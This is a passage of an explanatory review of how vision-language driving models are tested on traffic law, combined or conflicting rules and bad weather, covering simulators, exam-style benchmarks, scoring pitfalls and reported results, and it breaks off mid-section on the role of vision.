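# Testing whether vision-language driving models obey traffic rules and cope with bad weather

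## What these models are and how they are tested

Vision-language driving models take in camera images and text, and they answer questions about a road scene, choose a manoeuvre or steer the car. Researchers build most of them by adapting general models already trained on images and text from the internet. They hope this broad training will carry over to situations too rare for any driving dataset to cover. Older self-driving software either ran separate modules for perception, prediction and planning in sequence, or used one network to map camera images straight to steering. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise the modular systems because errors in one module carry into the next, and the single networks because they are opaque and take no instructions in words.

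A car on a public road has to obey traffic law in rain, fog, snow and darkness as well as in clear daylight. Evaluators test for this with methods that range from written exams to simulated drives, and the systems they test vary just as widely. A high score on a licence exam is hard to compare with an error-free drive through a simulated town, because the system that took the exam may be a chat model that has never controlled a car.

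### One junction, three kinds of system

In this example, a car approaches a junction on a wet road at night. It is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), and the stop line is 16 metres ahead. There is a stop sign at the kerb, and nothing else is moving.

A vision-language model (VLM) receives the camera image and a written question, and returns text, which does not itself control the car. For example, if the question is what the car should do next, a good answer might be that it must stop at the line, give way and then go on. Inside the model, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a bridging network aligns those features with the ones that represent words, and a language model generates the answer piece by piece. General chat models that accept pictures are also VLMs, and some papers call them multimodal large language models.

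A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives the same image, usually with a route instruction such as "go straight on" and the car's current speed, and it outputs motion. In slightly simplified form, Hu and colleagues write the arrangement as

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

where $x$ is everything that comes in at time $t$, $F$ is the VLM at the core, and $H$ is an action head, the component that turns the core's internal representation into an action $a_t$. The action can be a list of waypoints (positions the car should reach at fixed moments), or it can be a steering angle, a throttle value and a brake value. At the junction, a VLA that outputs one waypoint per second might give 7, 12, 15 and 16 metres ahead. That is steady braking, with the car at rest on the line after four seconds. If glare off the wet road hid the sign, the same model might give 8, 16, 24 and 32 metres, and the car would drive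 through at constant speed. Some VLAs also produce a sentence of explanation, but the tester still has to look at the path, since a correct sentence about the stop sign can accompany a path that runs straight past it.

A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path and speed, and it can work without images. For example, PDM-Lite, which Sima, Renz and colleagues built from hand-written rules in *DriveLM* (2023), sets a target speed based on any slower vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign or traffic light ahead. For the junction, its input amounts to a short list (own speed 8 metres per second, stop sign in 16 metres, no vehicle in front), and its output is a speed that falls to zero. The list does not include darkness or rain. A perfect record at stop signs therefore shows that such a planner applies the rule, but not whether a camera would have detected the sign.

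Many cars would combine a VLM with a planner. In what Hu and colleagues call a dual-system design, the VLM works slowly and supplies guidance as text or numbers, and the planner quickly turns that guidance into a path the car can physically follow. If such a car runs a stop sign, the fault may lie in the guidance or in the planner, and a test of the whole car will not by itself show which.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

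In an open-loop test, the model's output does not change what happens next. The tester might show a VLM a fixed picture, ask a question and mark the answer, or take a recorded drive, ask a model for a path and measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what happens next. For example, if it brakes late at a junction, the car ends up further forward, and the model has to respond to a different camera view.

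Only a model that drives can commit an infraction, meaning a traffic violation or collision that the simulator detects and penalises. If a model that only answers questions picks "continue without stopping", that is a wrong answer, and the tester learns that the model either lacks the rule or missed the sign. In an open-loop test, the model's predicted path may cross the stop line, but the violation is hypothetical because the recorded car stopped and the next frame comes from where it stood.

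Failures in closed-loop tests are harder to diagnose. A car that ran a stop sign may have missed the sign, or detected it and braked too late. Simulators usually combine route completion and infraction penalties into a single driving score, which does not separate these causes. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model had trouble interpreting its images. PDM-Lite, which needs no camera to find a stop sign, scored only 44% on the official long CARLA validation routes in experiments by Sima and colleagues. Asking a model questions about the same scene can help to separate the causes, which is one good reason to keep using questions in testing.

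The other reason is the amount of computing required. Sima and colleagues built the driving model DriveLM-Agent on BLIP-2, a general VLM from 2023. It processed 0.16 frames per second, while by their account the CARLA simulator requires 20, or 125 times as many. They suggested compressing the model or running only its last stage at full rate, and in the meantime they tested it open-loop. Later models are faster, but testing one on a drive still takes far more computing than asking it a question.

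Sima and colleagues acknowledge that in open-loop path tests, the car's recent motion, supplied as an input, is enough for low errors on the existing benchmarks. This is presumably because a car at steady speed mostly keeps going. A model could therefore do well while hardly using the image. Sima and colleagues withheld that input and scored only moments when the driver's intention changed. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, cite the known limits of open-loop path tests as a reason to examine the models' answers instead of predicted paths.

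### Why a small error is not lawful driving

Developers of driving models have long reported trajectory error and collision rate. Trajectory error, often written L2, is the distance in metres between the predicted path and the recorded driver's path. Both are useful, but neither measures whether the driving is legal.

For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human drove a simulated car to produce training data. The driver kept below 60 km/h and tried to avoid cars and pedestrians, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A model that copied this driver perfectly would have a trajectory error of zero but would still run red lights and stop signs.

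Average error can miss a violation even when the recorded driver obeys the law. Suppose that at the wet junction the recorded driver stops on the line (7, 12, 15, 16 metres) and the model predicts a rolling stop (7, 12, 15.5, 17.5 metres). The average error is half a metre. In the comparison by Sima and colleagues, the best version of DriveLM-Agent averaged 1.39 metres, and UniAD, a driving-specific network of the same period that works from video, averaged 0.80. Those errors counted as good, and the rolling stop's is smaller, so the score would not reveal the violation. The collision rate would not reveal it either, because the cross street is empty.

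A model that lawfully stops a few metres short of the line can also receive a larger error than the one that rolls over it. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that benchmarks for driving models mostly measure path deviation and collisions and neglect whether the model understands the rules.

Even a closed-loop test measures whether a model obeys traffic rules only if someone has decided which violations to count. In the first experiments on the CARLA simulator, reported in *CARLA* (2017), Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues let their driving agents ignore speed limits and traffic lights. They counted an episode as successful if the car reached its destination within a time budget.

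### The datasets underneath

Research on driving with language began with questions about what is on the road. DriveLM is the best-known dataset of this kind. Sima and colleagues arranged its questions as a graph, in which earlier answers feed later ones. The questions cover what the important objects are, what each will do next, which actions are safe, and finally how the car should move. The part built on real recordings has 4,871 frames with about 91 question-answer pairs each. Five domain experts designed the templates for the manually answered questions, and people with driving experience did the labelling.

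DriveLM includes signs among the "traffic elements" that the model has to locate and categorise, but its questions don't ask what a sign requires the driver to do. They ask for safe actions, and driving straight on at an empty junction may well be safe in the sense of hitting nothing. A second part of DriveLM, made in simulation, comes a little closer, because its questions were generated automatically from PDM-Lite's drives, which made it possible to record which of the planner's rules had triggered. Ma and colleagues still place DriveLM among the benchmarks that lack a systematic assessment of traffic rules.

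The real recordings in DriveLM and many other driving-language datasets come from nuScenes. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, drove two cars around Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser range sensor), and selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds. They chose scenes with interesting content, such as dense traffic, construction sites, jaywalkers and the occasional animal. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the roughly 40,000 annotated keyframes and night for 11.6%. They list sun, rain and clouds as the weather on their routes and don't mention fog or snow. If rain and darkness were independent, about 2% of the keyframes, some 900, would show a wet road at night. Only a fraction of those would contain a stop sign, which leaves little material for testing the junction above.

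The recordings are also biased toward driving straight, and so are the questions based on them. Xie and colleagues found that "Going Straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions on the car's own next movement. A model that always chose it would score above 70% without an image, so they rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark, DriveBench.

Datasets about traffic law came later and use a different source of images. Ma and colleagues compare ten driving-language datasets. Seven contain no traffic rules, and three of those seven use nuScenes. The three that do test rules (IDKB, DriveQA and their own DriveCombo) all take at least some of their images from CARLA.

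### CARLA, the shared simulator

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017. A server simulates the town and renders what the car's cameras would show. A client containing the model under test receives the sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands, and this repeats until the drive ends. Separate commands set the weather, the light and the number of cars and pedestrians. An evaluator can therefore test a model at the same junction at noon and again in the rain at sunset, with everything else held fixed, which no recorded drive allows.

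The simulator also records the facts needed to judge whether a car has broken traffic law. From the start it could report collisions, the share of the car's footprint on a pavement or in a wrong-way lane, the state of the traffic lights and the speed limit at the car's position. The first version had two small towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. It has grown considerably since. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses six of its maps, describes it as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms.

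Three properties of CARLA limit what a result can mean:

- Its weather is visual. According to a documentation page, CARLA's *1st. World and client*, weather changes do not affect the physics and only alter what the camera sensors capture. At the wet junction the sign may be harder to make out, but the rain setting by itself does not lengthen the braking distance. A rain test in CARLA is a test of perception.
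- For most of its history it supported only right-hand traffic. Posting for the project, MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, announced support for left-hand traffic in September 2025, which opened the simulator to the road rules of countries such as the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Results from earlier versions say little about driving there.
- There is more than one CARLA. In the notes to CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024), the developers expected versions on an older and a newer graphics engine to coexist for the foreseeable future. Since the newer engine renders differently, a weather score should come with its version number.

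### The kinds of test

Evaluators who want to cover both traffic law and weather can choose from five kinds of test, ranging from inexpensive written questions to recordings made in bad weather.

| Kind of test | What the system receives | What the evaluator scores | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A question about a sign or a rule, often with a still picture | Share of right answers | Open |
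| Combined rules | A scene in which several rules apply at once, or conflict | Share of right answers | Open |
| Simulated driving | Live sensor data from a simulator such as CARLA | Infractions on a route, or compliance with one rule | Closed |
| Artificial weather | Camera images with added fog, rain, snow or darkness | Change from the score on clean images | Mostly open |
| Recorded weather | Images from real drives in rain, fog, snow or darkness | Right answers, or trajectory error | Mostly open |

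## Exam questions on signs and traffic law

Researchers test models with multiple-choice questions like those in the written theory test that learner drivers usually have to pass. Each question is about a sign or a rule, often with a picture, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Most published scores are for general chat models.

### Where the questions come from

The easiest way to get exam questions is to take them from practice tests already online. *Utilizing Background Knowledge for Robust Reasoning over Traffic Situations* (2022) describes HDT-QA, a collection of US practice questions for motorcyclists, car drivers and commercial drivers, taken from a website that covers every state. The compilers wanted to test models that read only text, so they dropped every question with a picture, including those on traffic signs. A version of the collection in *A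 Study of Situational Reasoning for Traffic Understanding* (2023) has 9,456 training questions and 500 test questions.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*, built a much broader dataset, IDKB, from 206 handbooks and legal documents (23,847 pages) and from theory tests for cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. The tests come from 15 countries and are in nine languages. IDKB has 1,016,956 entries, of which 84% are test questions. There are considerably fewer distinct questions, because GPT-4o, a general chat model from 2024, produced up to three rewordings of each one. If every rewording survived the quality checks, only about a quarter of the 854,000 test questions would be originals.

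Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) present the DriveQA question set in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions with explanations from the official driver's handbooks of the 50 US states and Washington, DC. They then checked the questions by hand in several rounds and discarded ambiguous ones, which left about 26,000 text questions. Another 448,000 questions have images, mostly from the CARLA simulator. CARLA lacks most traffic signs, so Wei and colleagues added 3D models of 220 US signs. For right-of-way questions, they placed cars of different colours at its junctions. The simulator records where every car and sign is, along with the camera angle, distance, weather and time of day.

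IDKB also has a simulated part, with 112,388 questions on signs. Lu and colleagues drove a car manually in the CARLA simulator for about 20 hours, wrote one description for each sign, and had a program attach it to every frame in which the sign appeared. This saves work, but any mistake in a description spreads to all of that sign's frames. In the examples they print, the answer marked correct for a stop sign describes it as hexagonal, although stop signs have eight sides.

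Two other benchmarks rely more on human authors. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents VLADBench, which uses street photographs and video selected from 12 public datasets. Five hired annotators spent about five minutes on each item. Of the roughly 12,000 questions, 2,369 concern traffic knowledge. *TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of the same name with only 837 items. Every item on regulations has to cite the clause or standard that makes its answer correct.

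Most of the handbooks and practice tests are public. As Wei and colleagues point out, models trained on the open web may have seen them already, so a high score on text questions may partly reflect recall of the test. This is less of a worry for images that a simulator rendered for the benchmark.

### Wrong options and marking

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on its wrong options. One DriveQA question shows a yellow diamond with the words "SLOW TRAFFIC AHEAD", and the wrong options are a 45 mph zone ahead and two kinds of dead end. A model that can read the sign can answer correctly without knowing any traffic law. When Wei and colleagues took the wrong options from the same category of sign as the right one, and used only numbers as options for signs that show numbers, GPT-4o's accuracy on signs fell from 94.1% to 79.4%.

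Li and colleagues built in this difficulty from the start by drawing each question's wrong options from the right answers to all the questions in its task, so that the options resemble one another. Each question has between 4 and 10 options. Gong and colleagues wrote "near-miss" options, each containing one identifiable error such as a missing condition or a confused concept. They also normally limited the longest option to 1.25 times the length of the shortest, because a right answer that needs several qualifications tends to be the longest, and a model can learn to pick it for that reason.

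The marking program has to find a letter in the model's reply before it can compare that letter with the correct one. For IDKB, the program looks for the word "Option" followed by a letter, then for "is" followed by a letter, and finally for any capital letters. A model that writes out the right answer without giving its letter will usually get no mark.

Some IDKB questions have several right answers, and partly right replies earn no credit. For example, a French question asks at what speeds a motorcycle may travel in a *zone de rencontre*, a street that pedestrians share with traffic. The options are 10, 20, 30 and 40 km/h, and the model must choose both 10 and 20.

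Open questions are harder to mark. Lu and colleagues compare the model's reply with a reference answer, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning, measured by a separate language model, and 30% to overlapping words. But two very similar sentences can have opposite legal meanings, such as "you must give way to the tram" and "you need not give way to the tram". Li and colleagues object to word-overlap scores for this reason and use closed questions instead.

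Their own scores need some care too. For most tasks in VLADBench, including those on traffic knowledge, the score is

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.2 \times \text{format compliance}$$

where format compliance is the share of replies in the requested form. A model that always replies in the right form and guesses among four options would average $0.8 \times 25 + 0.2 \times 100 = 40$ points. With ten options it would still average 28.

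### One question from picture to mark

One DriveQA question that Wei and colleagues print shows three cars arriving at the same time at a junction without signs or lights. The yellow car will turn left, and the red and blue cars will go straight. The model has to say who has the right of way: (A) yellow, (B) red, (C) blue, or (D) nobody needs to yield, because there is no conflict.

The question gives each car's intended movement, but only the picture shows where the cars are. To reason out the answer, the model has to locate the three cars, recognize that blue is approaching from red's right, and apply two rules. At an uncontrolled junction, a driver gives way to traffic from the right, so blue goes before red. A car going straight on has priority over one turning left, so blue also goes before yellow. The answer is C. The program finds the model's letter and records a 1 if it matches the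 key and a 0 if it doesn't.

Someone who picks a letter at random gets a 1 a quarter of the time. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score $s$ with four options is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

GPT-4o scored 50.5% on DriveQA's questions about crossroads seen from ground level, but by this formula it knew about 34% of the answers. Its score on signs drops much less, from 94.1% to 92%. Guessing therefore inflates middling scores far more than scores near the top.

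The 25% floor assumes that all four options look equally plausible to a model that doesn't know the answer. In the question about the three cars, a model without the picture could still suspect that the car turning left has to wait, and that three cars crossing at once must conflict somewhere. It would then have a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly between red and blue. Testing the model on the same questions without the images, as a text-only control, would show how high the floor is.

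The expected score from random guessing also depends on how many options each question has. The 2022 version of HDT-QA has 131 questions with two options, 2,398 with three, 7,558 with four and 40 with five, so random guessing would average 27.3%. If a question has two right answers out of four, a model that is told there are two has a 1 in 6 chance of guessing both. If it isn't told how many are right, the chance drops to 1 in 15.

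Several models score below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so ignorance alone does not explain their results. Two older VLMs that Wei and colleagues tested, LLaVA-1.5 and VILA-1.5, averaged 23.5% and 20.8% on DriveQA's image questions. On IDKB's multiple-choice exam questions, all 13 open-source models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 10% and 18%. Formatting is part of the explanation, since Yi-VL, one of the 13, replied in the requested form only 11% of the time. Language also matters, and some models got every question from Japan, Korea or Spain wrong. But XComposer followed the format 99% of the time and still scored only 13%, so there must be other causes, such as a preference for certain answer letters. These scores are therefore a poor measure of how much traffic law the models know.

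### Rules in words and rules in pictures

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o had the highest overall IDKB score, 0.64, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 0.58. Both are general chat models from 2024. The overall score is not the share of questions answered correctly, because it averages results on exam questions and simulated sign questions, and combines multiple-choice accuracy with similarity scores for open questions. GPT-4o got 53% of the multiple-choice exam questions right and 87% of the multiple-choice questions on simulated signs. Gemini got 41% and 85%.

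Both models could usually name a sign in a simulated street but missed about half of what a human learner has to know. Results varied widely by country, and GPT-4o scored above 80% on the British questions. The proprietary models did better on multiple-choice questions about driving technique and defensive driving than on those about signs or laws and regulations. Common sense helps with questions about technique and defensive driving, but it can't supply legal facts such as a blood-alcohol limit.

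DriveQA's text questions support the same conclusion. The language models tested, all from 2024, received no images. GPT-4o averaged 92.0% with step-by-step reasoning and relevant handbook passages supplied. It may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Its accuracy on speed and distance limits was 76.7%, the lowest of the three hard categories that Wei and colleagues list. Gemma-2 9B, a smaller open model, averaged 71.0% without step-by-step reasoning or handbook passages and 76.9% with both. Wei and colleagues report that even fine-tuned models had trouble with numerical questions, including those on alcohol limits.

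Models in DriveQA often get right-of-way questions wrong, mainly when the questions rely on images. GPT-4o scored 97.3% on text questions about right-of-way and lane selection, but between 50.5% and 60.4% on images of junctions. The comparison is not exact, because the text questions came with handbook passages and cover a wider range of situations. Still, the gap of about 40 points suggests that GPT-4o could apply the priority rules but had trouble identifying the cars' positions in the images.

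The camera angle explains only some of the errors. GPT-4o scored 5 to 9 points higher when it saw the junction from above, where it is easier to tell who is on whose right, but it still got about 40% of the questions with that view wrong.

TRIP-Evaluate has results for newer general models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-flash-preview. Gemini scored highest on the full benchmark, at 88.8%, and no other model reached 85%. Gong and colleagues also include engineering calculations, trip planning and laser-scan data, and they report no separate result for the regulation items, so these scores don't measure knowledge of traffic law alone. On the text questions, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models all exceeded 85%, so newer models have improved there. Most models still did worse on images than on text, although Gemini did slightly better. Questions about signs produced the largest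 share of errors among the traffic-management items. Neither TRIP-Evaluate nor the older exams can show how the flagship models of late 2026 would do.

### Reading a sign and knowing which lane it governs

A driver has to recognise a sign, know what it requires, and work out whether it applies to their lane. Models can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

Sign recognition is fairly good in simulation and worse on real streets. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 94% on DriveQA's simulated signs and 84.7% on 1,303 real images of 166 types of sign, which Wei and colleagues took from the street-photo collection Mapillary. Real signs can be small, badly lit or half hidden.

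An average over sign types can also hide types that a model never recognises. Mini-InternVL, a small open VLM from 2024, recognised 64% of DriveQA's regulatory signs before any fine-tuning, but none of its playground, push-button or fire-truck signs. The ten hardest types across the open models include "no stopping", "no parking" and "weekday only". Common signs, such as speed limits, can dominate the average, so a model with a high score may still miss a "no stopping" sign and stop the car illegally.

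VLADBench is harder. It uses scenes chosen so that the important object does not stand out, and its questions cover traffic lights and road markings as well as signs. Of the models from 2024 and early 2025 that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open VLM, scored highest in this part with 70.8, and GPT-4o scored 69.1. If all their replies were in the right format, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 63% and 61%.

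Driving-specific VLMs did not do better. Senna, for example, scored 10.3. Perfect format compliance alone earns 20 points, so Senna must often have failed to answer in the requested format, and its low score may be due more to this than to poor knowledge of signs. Fine-tuning a small general model on DriveLM's driving questions raised its score a little, from 49.0 to 55.0.

VLADBench also asks whether the model's own car or another road user has the right of way. Scores were higher here, up to 81.4, possibly because the situations are simpler than those in DriveQA, where the model has to sort out three coloured cars. Another possible reason is that giving way is the right answer to most of the questions and the models nearly always choose it. That would explain why a model with about 4 billion parameters and one with 72 billion both scored exactly 80.58. Checking this would require the distribution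 of right answers.

The weakest results are on matching signals to lanes. For example, a car may be in the middle lane of three, with a red arrow above the left lane and a green light above the other two. A model that recognises both lights correctly can still stop for the red arrow. Li and colleagues test whether models can match lights and signs to lanes, and signs to one another. GPT-4o scored highest, at 41.3, and most models scored near 30. These tasks weight accuracy differently from the sign-recognition tasks, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

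Li and colleagues also tested the models after telling them in words what the lights showed and what kinds of lane there were. Results improved by 10% for matching lights to lanes and by 20% for deciding where a lane change is allowed, but accuracy was still around 60%. Even with this information, the models often couldn't tell which signal applied to which lane. An exam that only asks for the name of one large sign wouldn't detect this problem.

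### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning greatly raises exam scores. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four open VLMs on DriveQA's image questions and compared them with GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune. Each range in the table spans a model's lowest to highest accuracy across four types of junction view or four categories of sign.

| Model | Junctions, before | Junctions, after | Signs, before | Signs, after |
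|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–60% | – | 94–95% | – |
| Mini-InternVL | 25–28% | 74–87% | 45–66% | 91–97% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 19–31% | 74–86% | 38–53% | 82–94% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23–25% | 55–71% | 21–27% | 72–89% |
| VILA-1.5 | 16–20% | 48–57% | 21–28% | 83–95% |

After training, Mini-InternVL did much better than GPT-4o at junctions, despite having only 2 billion parameters. IDKB reports a similar gain for XComposer2, an open VLM from 2024, whose score on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 14% to 51%, close to GPT-4o's 53%.

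Some of this improvement is probably narrower than it looks. DriveQA's training and test images come from the same simulator and use the same 3D models of signs and cars. In IDKB, Lu and colleagues used 90% of the exam questions for training and the other 10% for testing. If rewordings of the same question were in both sets, a model could answer the test version correctly by remembering the training version. A model that initially scored below chance may also have improved just by learning to reply with a usable letter.

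The real photographs in Mapillary are a better check. After training on simulated signs, Mini-InternVL improved from 57% to 69% on these photographs, and VILA-1.5 from 34% to 61%. The training carried over to the photographs, although both models still did far worse on them than on simulated images. Neither reached the 84.7% that GPT-4o scored without any DriveQA training.

### From exam answers to driving data

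Lu and colleagues also tested whether traffic knowledge improves driving decisions, which is a more important question. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-VL-chat on path planning with nuScenes recordings, and another on the same data plus IDKB. With IDKB added, the average trajectory error fell from 1.13 to 0.77 metres and the collision rate from 0.61% to 0.37%. This is a 39% reduction in the collision rate, although the paper's text gives it as 65%.

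This is hard to attribute to knowledge of the law, because the second model saw far more driving-related material of every kind. An equal amount of driving text without rules might have helped just as much. Li and colleagues trained versions of a small VLM on different kinds of driving questions and then on about 4,000 nuScenes planning examples. The version trained on traffic knowledge predicted paths with an average error of 1.37 metres, compared with 1.24 metres for the version trained on recognising objects and road conditions, so questions without traffic law were at least as useful for this task.

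Wei and colleagues also tested models on nuScenes after training them on DriveQA alone, without any planning examples. One model's error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres, and another's from 2.98 to 2.91. The researchers admit that nuScenes recordings are mostly uneventful and contain few signs, which makes them poorly suited to measuring the benefits of learning signs.

The results on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real scenes labelled with driving actions and the reasons for them, are more informative. They are reported as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and wrongly chosen labels. Training on DriveQA alone lowered the mean F1 for choosing actions from 0.295 to 0.223. Training on BDD-OIA alone raised it to 0.491, and training on both raised it to 0.529. This suggests that exam knowledge helps a model that is also learning what to do in real scenes, but does not replace that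 learning.

A pass shows that a model can select the right rule when asked about it. On the road, the model has to notice the sign without being prompted, decide that it matters and act in time. At the wet junction described earlier, "Stop at the line" would get full marks in an exam however late the model noticed the sign, but the braking required depends on the distance left. From 8 metres per second, the car can stop within 16 metres by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. If the model notices the sign only 8 metres from the line, the car needs to brake at 4 metres per second squared. At 4 metres from the line, it needs 8 metres per second squared, which is probably more than its tyres can deliver on a wet road.

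## Rules that combine, conflict or differ by country

Most of the exam questions described so far test one rule at a time. On the road, several rules often apply at once, and they sometimes conflict. At the wet junction, for example, a police officer might be waving traffic past the stop sign, and the driver has to know whether the officer or the sign takes priority. The right answer can also depend on the country. Turning right at a red light is often legal in the United States but illegal in Singapore.

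Ma and colleagues built DriveCombo to test models on traffic rules that combine or conflict. They presented it at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, where the abstract calls it DriveCTR. The benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four images, on the rules of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia.

### From traffic codes to pairs of rules

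Ma and colleagues started from the official driving manuals and traffic codes of the five countries. Using a language model and human checks, they split compound rules into single ones, each linking one situation to one action. They then gave every rule three labels:

- **What triggers it.** A static rule depends on a sign, a road marking, the type of road or another fixed condition. A dynamic rule depends on what other road users do.
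- **Which action it concerns.** The list has 23 actions, such as overtaking, making a U-turn, using fog lights and yielding. Speed limits form a category of their own.
- **What it requires.** The action is permitted, obligatory or forbidden.

For example, the ban on overtaking across a solid yellow centre line is a static rule that forbids overtaking.

Next, they paired rules that concern the same action. A language model discarded pairs whose situations can't occur together, such as a rule for merging where signs allow it and a ban on merging at a "no merging" sign. The labels then determined the level of difficulty:

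| Level | Rules in the scene |
|---|---|
| 1 | One rule |
| 2 | Two static rules that don't conflict |
| 3 | Two dynamic rules that don't conflict |
| 4 | One static and one dynamic rule that don't conflict |
| 5 | Two rules that conflict |

Two rules conflict if one requires an action and the other forbids it. A rule that permits an action counts as compatible with one that forbids it, because a driver can obey both by not taking the action.

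This definition is somewhat crude, because the labels leave out how the driver should carry out the action. For example, "overtake on the left" could be labelled an obligation and "do not overtake on a bridge" a ban. The two rules would then count as a conflict, even though a driver who stays behind the slower car obeys both.

### One pair of rules through the formula

Speed rules need a different definition of conflict. In *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn each rule into a range of allowed speeds, and two rules conflict if their ranges don't overlap.

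Take a rule that limits cars to 30 km/h when fog reduces visibility to less than 50 metres. Ma and colleagues label it static, and its range is 0 to 30. Suppose that the car is on an expressway with a minimum speed of 110 km/h and a maximum of 120. Both rules concern speed and fog can occur on an expressway, so they form a valid pair. The overlap is

$$[0, 30] \cap [110, 120] = \varnothing$$

No speed satisfies both rules, so this pair belongs to level 5. If the second rule is an ordinary 70 km/h limit instead, the overlap is

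$$[0, 30] \cap [0, 70] = [0, 30]$$

Any speed up to 30 km/h is now lawful. Since both rules are static, this pair belongs to level 2.

When rules conflict, the ranges don't determine an answer, so Ma and colleagues use a fixed order of priority. From highest to lowest, the priorities are pedestrian safety, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way between road users, defensive driving, and emergency exceptions. At the wet junction, the officer outranks the stop sign, so the correct answer is to drive on.

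The expressway pair is more awkward because the order has no obvious place for weather. If the fog rule counts as defensive driving and the minimum speed is on a sign, the sign takes precedence. The "correct" answer would then be to drive at 110 km/h or more, fast enough to cover 50 metres in about 1.6 seconds. A human reviewer would presumably reject that question, but it shows that a fixed order can't settle every conflict sensibly.

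### From a pair of rules to a picture

A language model writes a short description of a scene in which both rules apply, then converts it into a structured list of the road users, their relative positions, the type of road and the weather. A program turns the list into a file that CARLA can run, with a starting position and a path for every road user. A camera at the front of the car records four frames.

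In this open-loop test, the model being evaluated receives the frames, the country's name, a question such as "What should the driver do in this situation?" and four possible answers.

### Results for 14 models

Ma and colleagues tested 14 general VLMs, nearly all from 2025. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column gives the results for conflicts when the models received a written description of the scene instead of the images.

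| Model | One rule | Two static | Two dynamic | One of each | Conflict | Conflict, scene in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 | 46.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 80.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.5 | 76.1 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
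| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 72.1 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.6 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 62.3 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.9 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 74.0 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 33.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.3 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 29.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.8 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
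| Llama 3.2 11B | 52.5 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 41.9 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 53.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Every model did worse as the rules became harder to combine, and scores fell by far the most when rules conflicted. Corrected for guessing with the formula in the section on exams, GPT-5 pro's score was about 83% on single rules and only 26% on conflicts. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 25.1% on conflicts before correction, about what random guessing would give.

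Thirty human drivers answered 100 randomly selected questions from each level and got more than 98% right. Ma and colleagues don't give a separate human score for conflicts.

They also tried scenes with three, four and five rules. GPT-5 pro had the following results:

| Rules in the scene | All static | All dynamic | Mixed | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 42.2 |
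| 4 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 55.0 | 34.8 |

Ma and colleagues say the large models' scores drop by more than 20 points when a scene has four or five rules. GPT-5 pro's score drops that much only for static rules, with five in the scene. Its other drops from two rules to five are between 9 and 15 points.

Some small models scored well below the guessing rate. Llama 3.2 got 8.7% of the conflicts involving five rules right. As with the lowest exam scores, lack of knowledge alone can't explain this.

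### How much of the failure is due to vision

A model might fail a conflict question because it can't tell from the images what is happening. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the images with the written scene descriptions and kept the questions and options the same. The model then doesn't have to recognise an ambulance or a lane marking, because it is named in the text.

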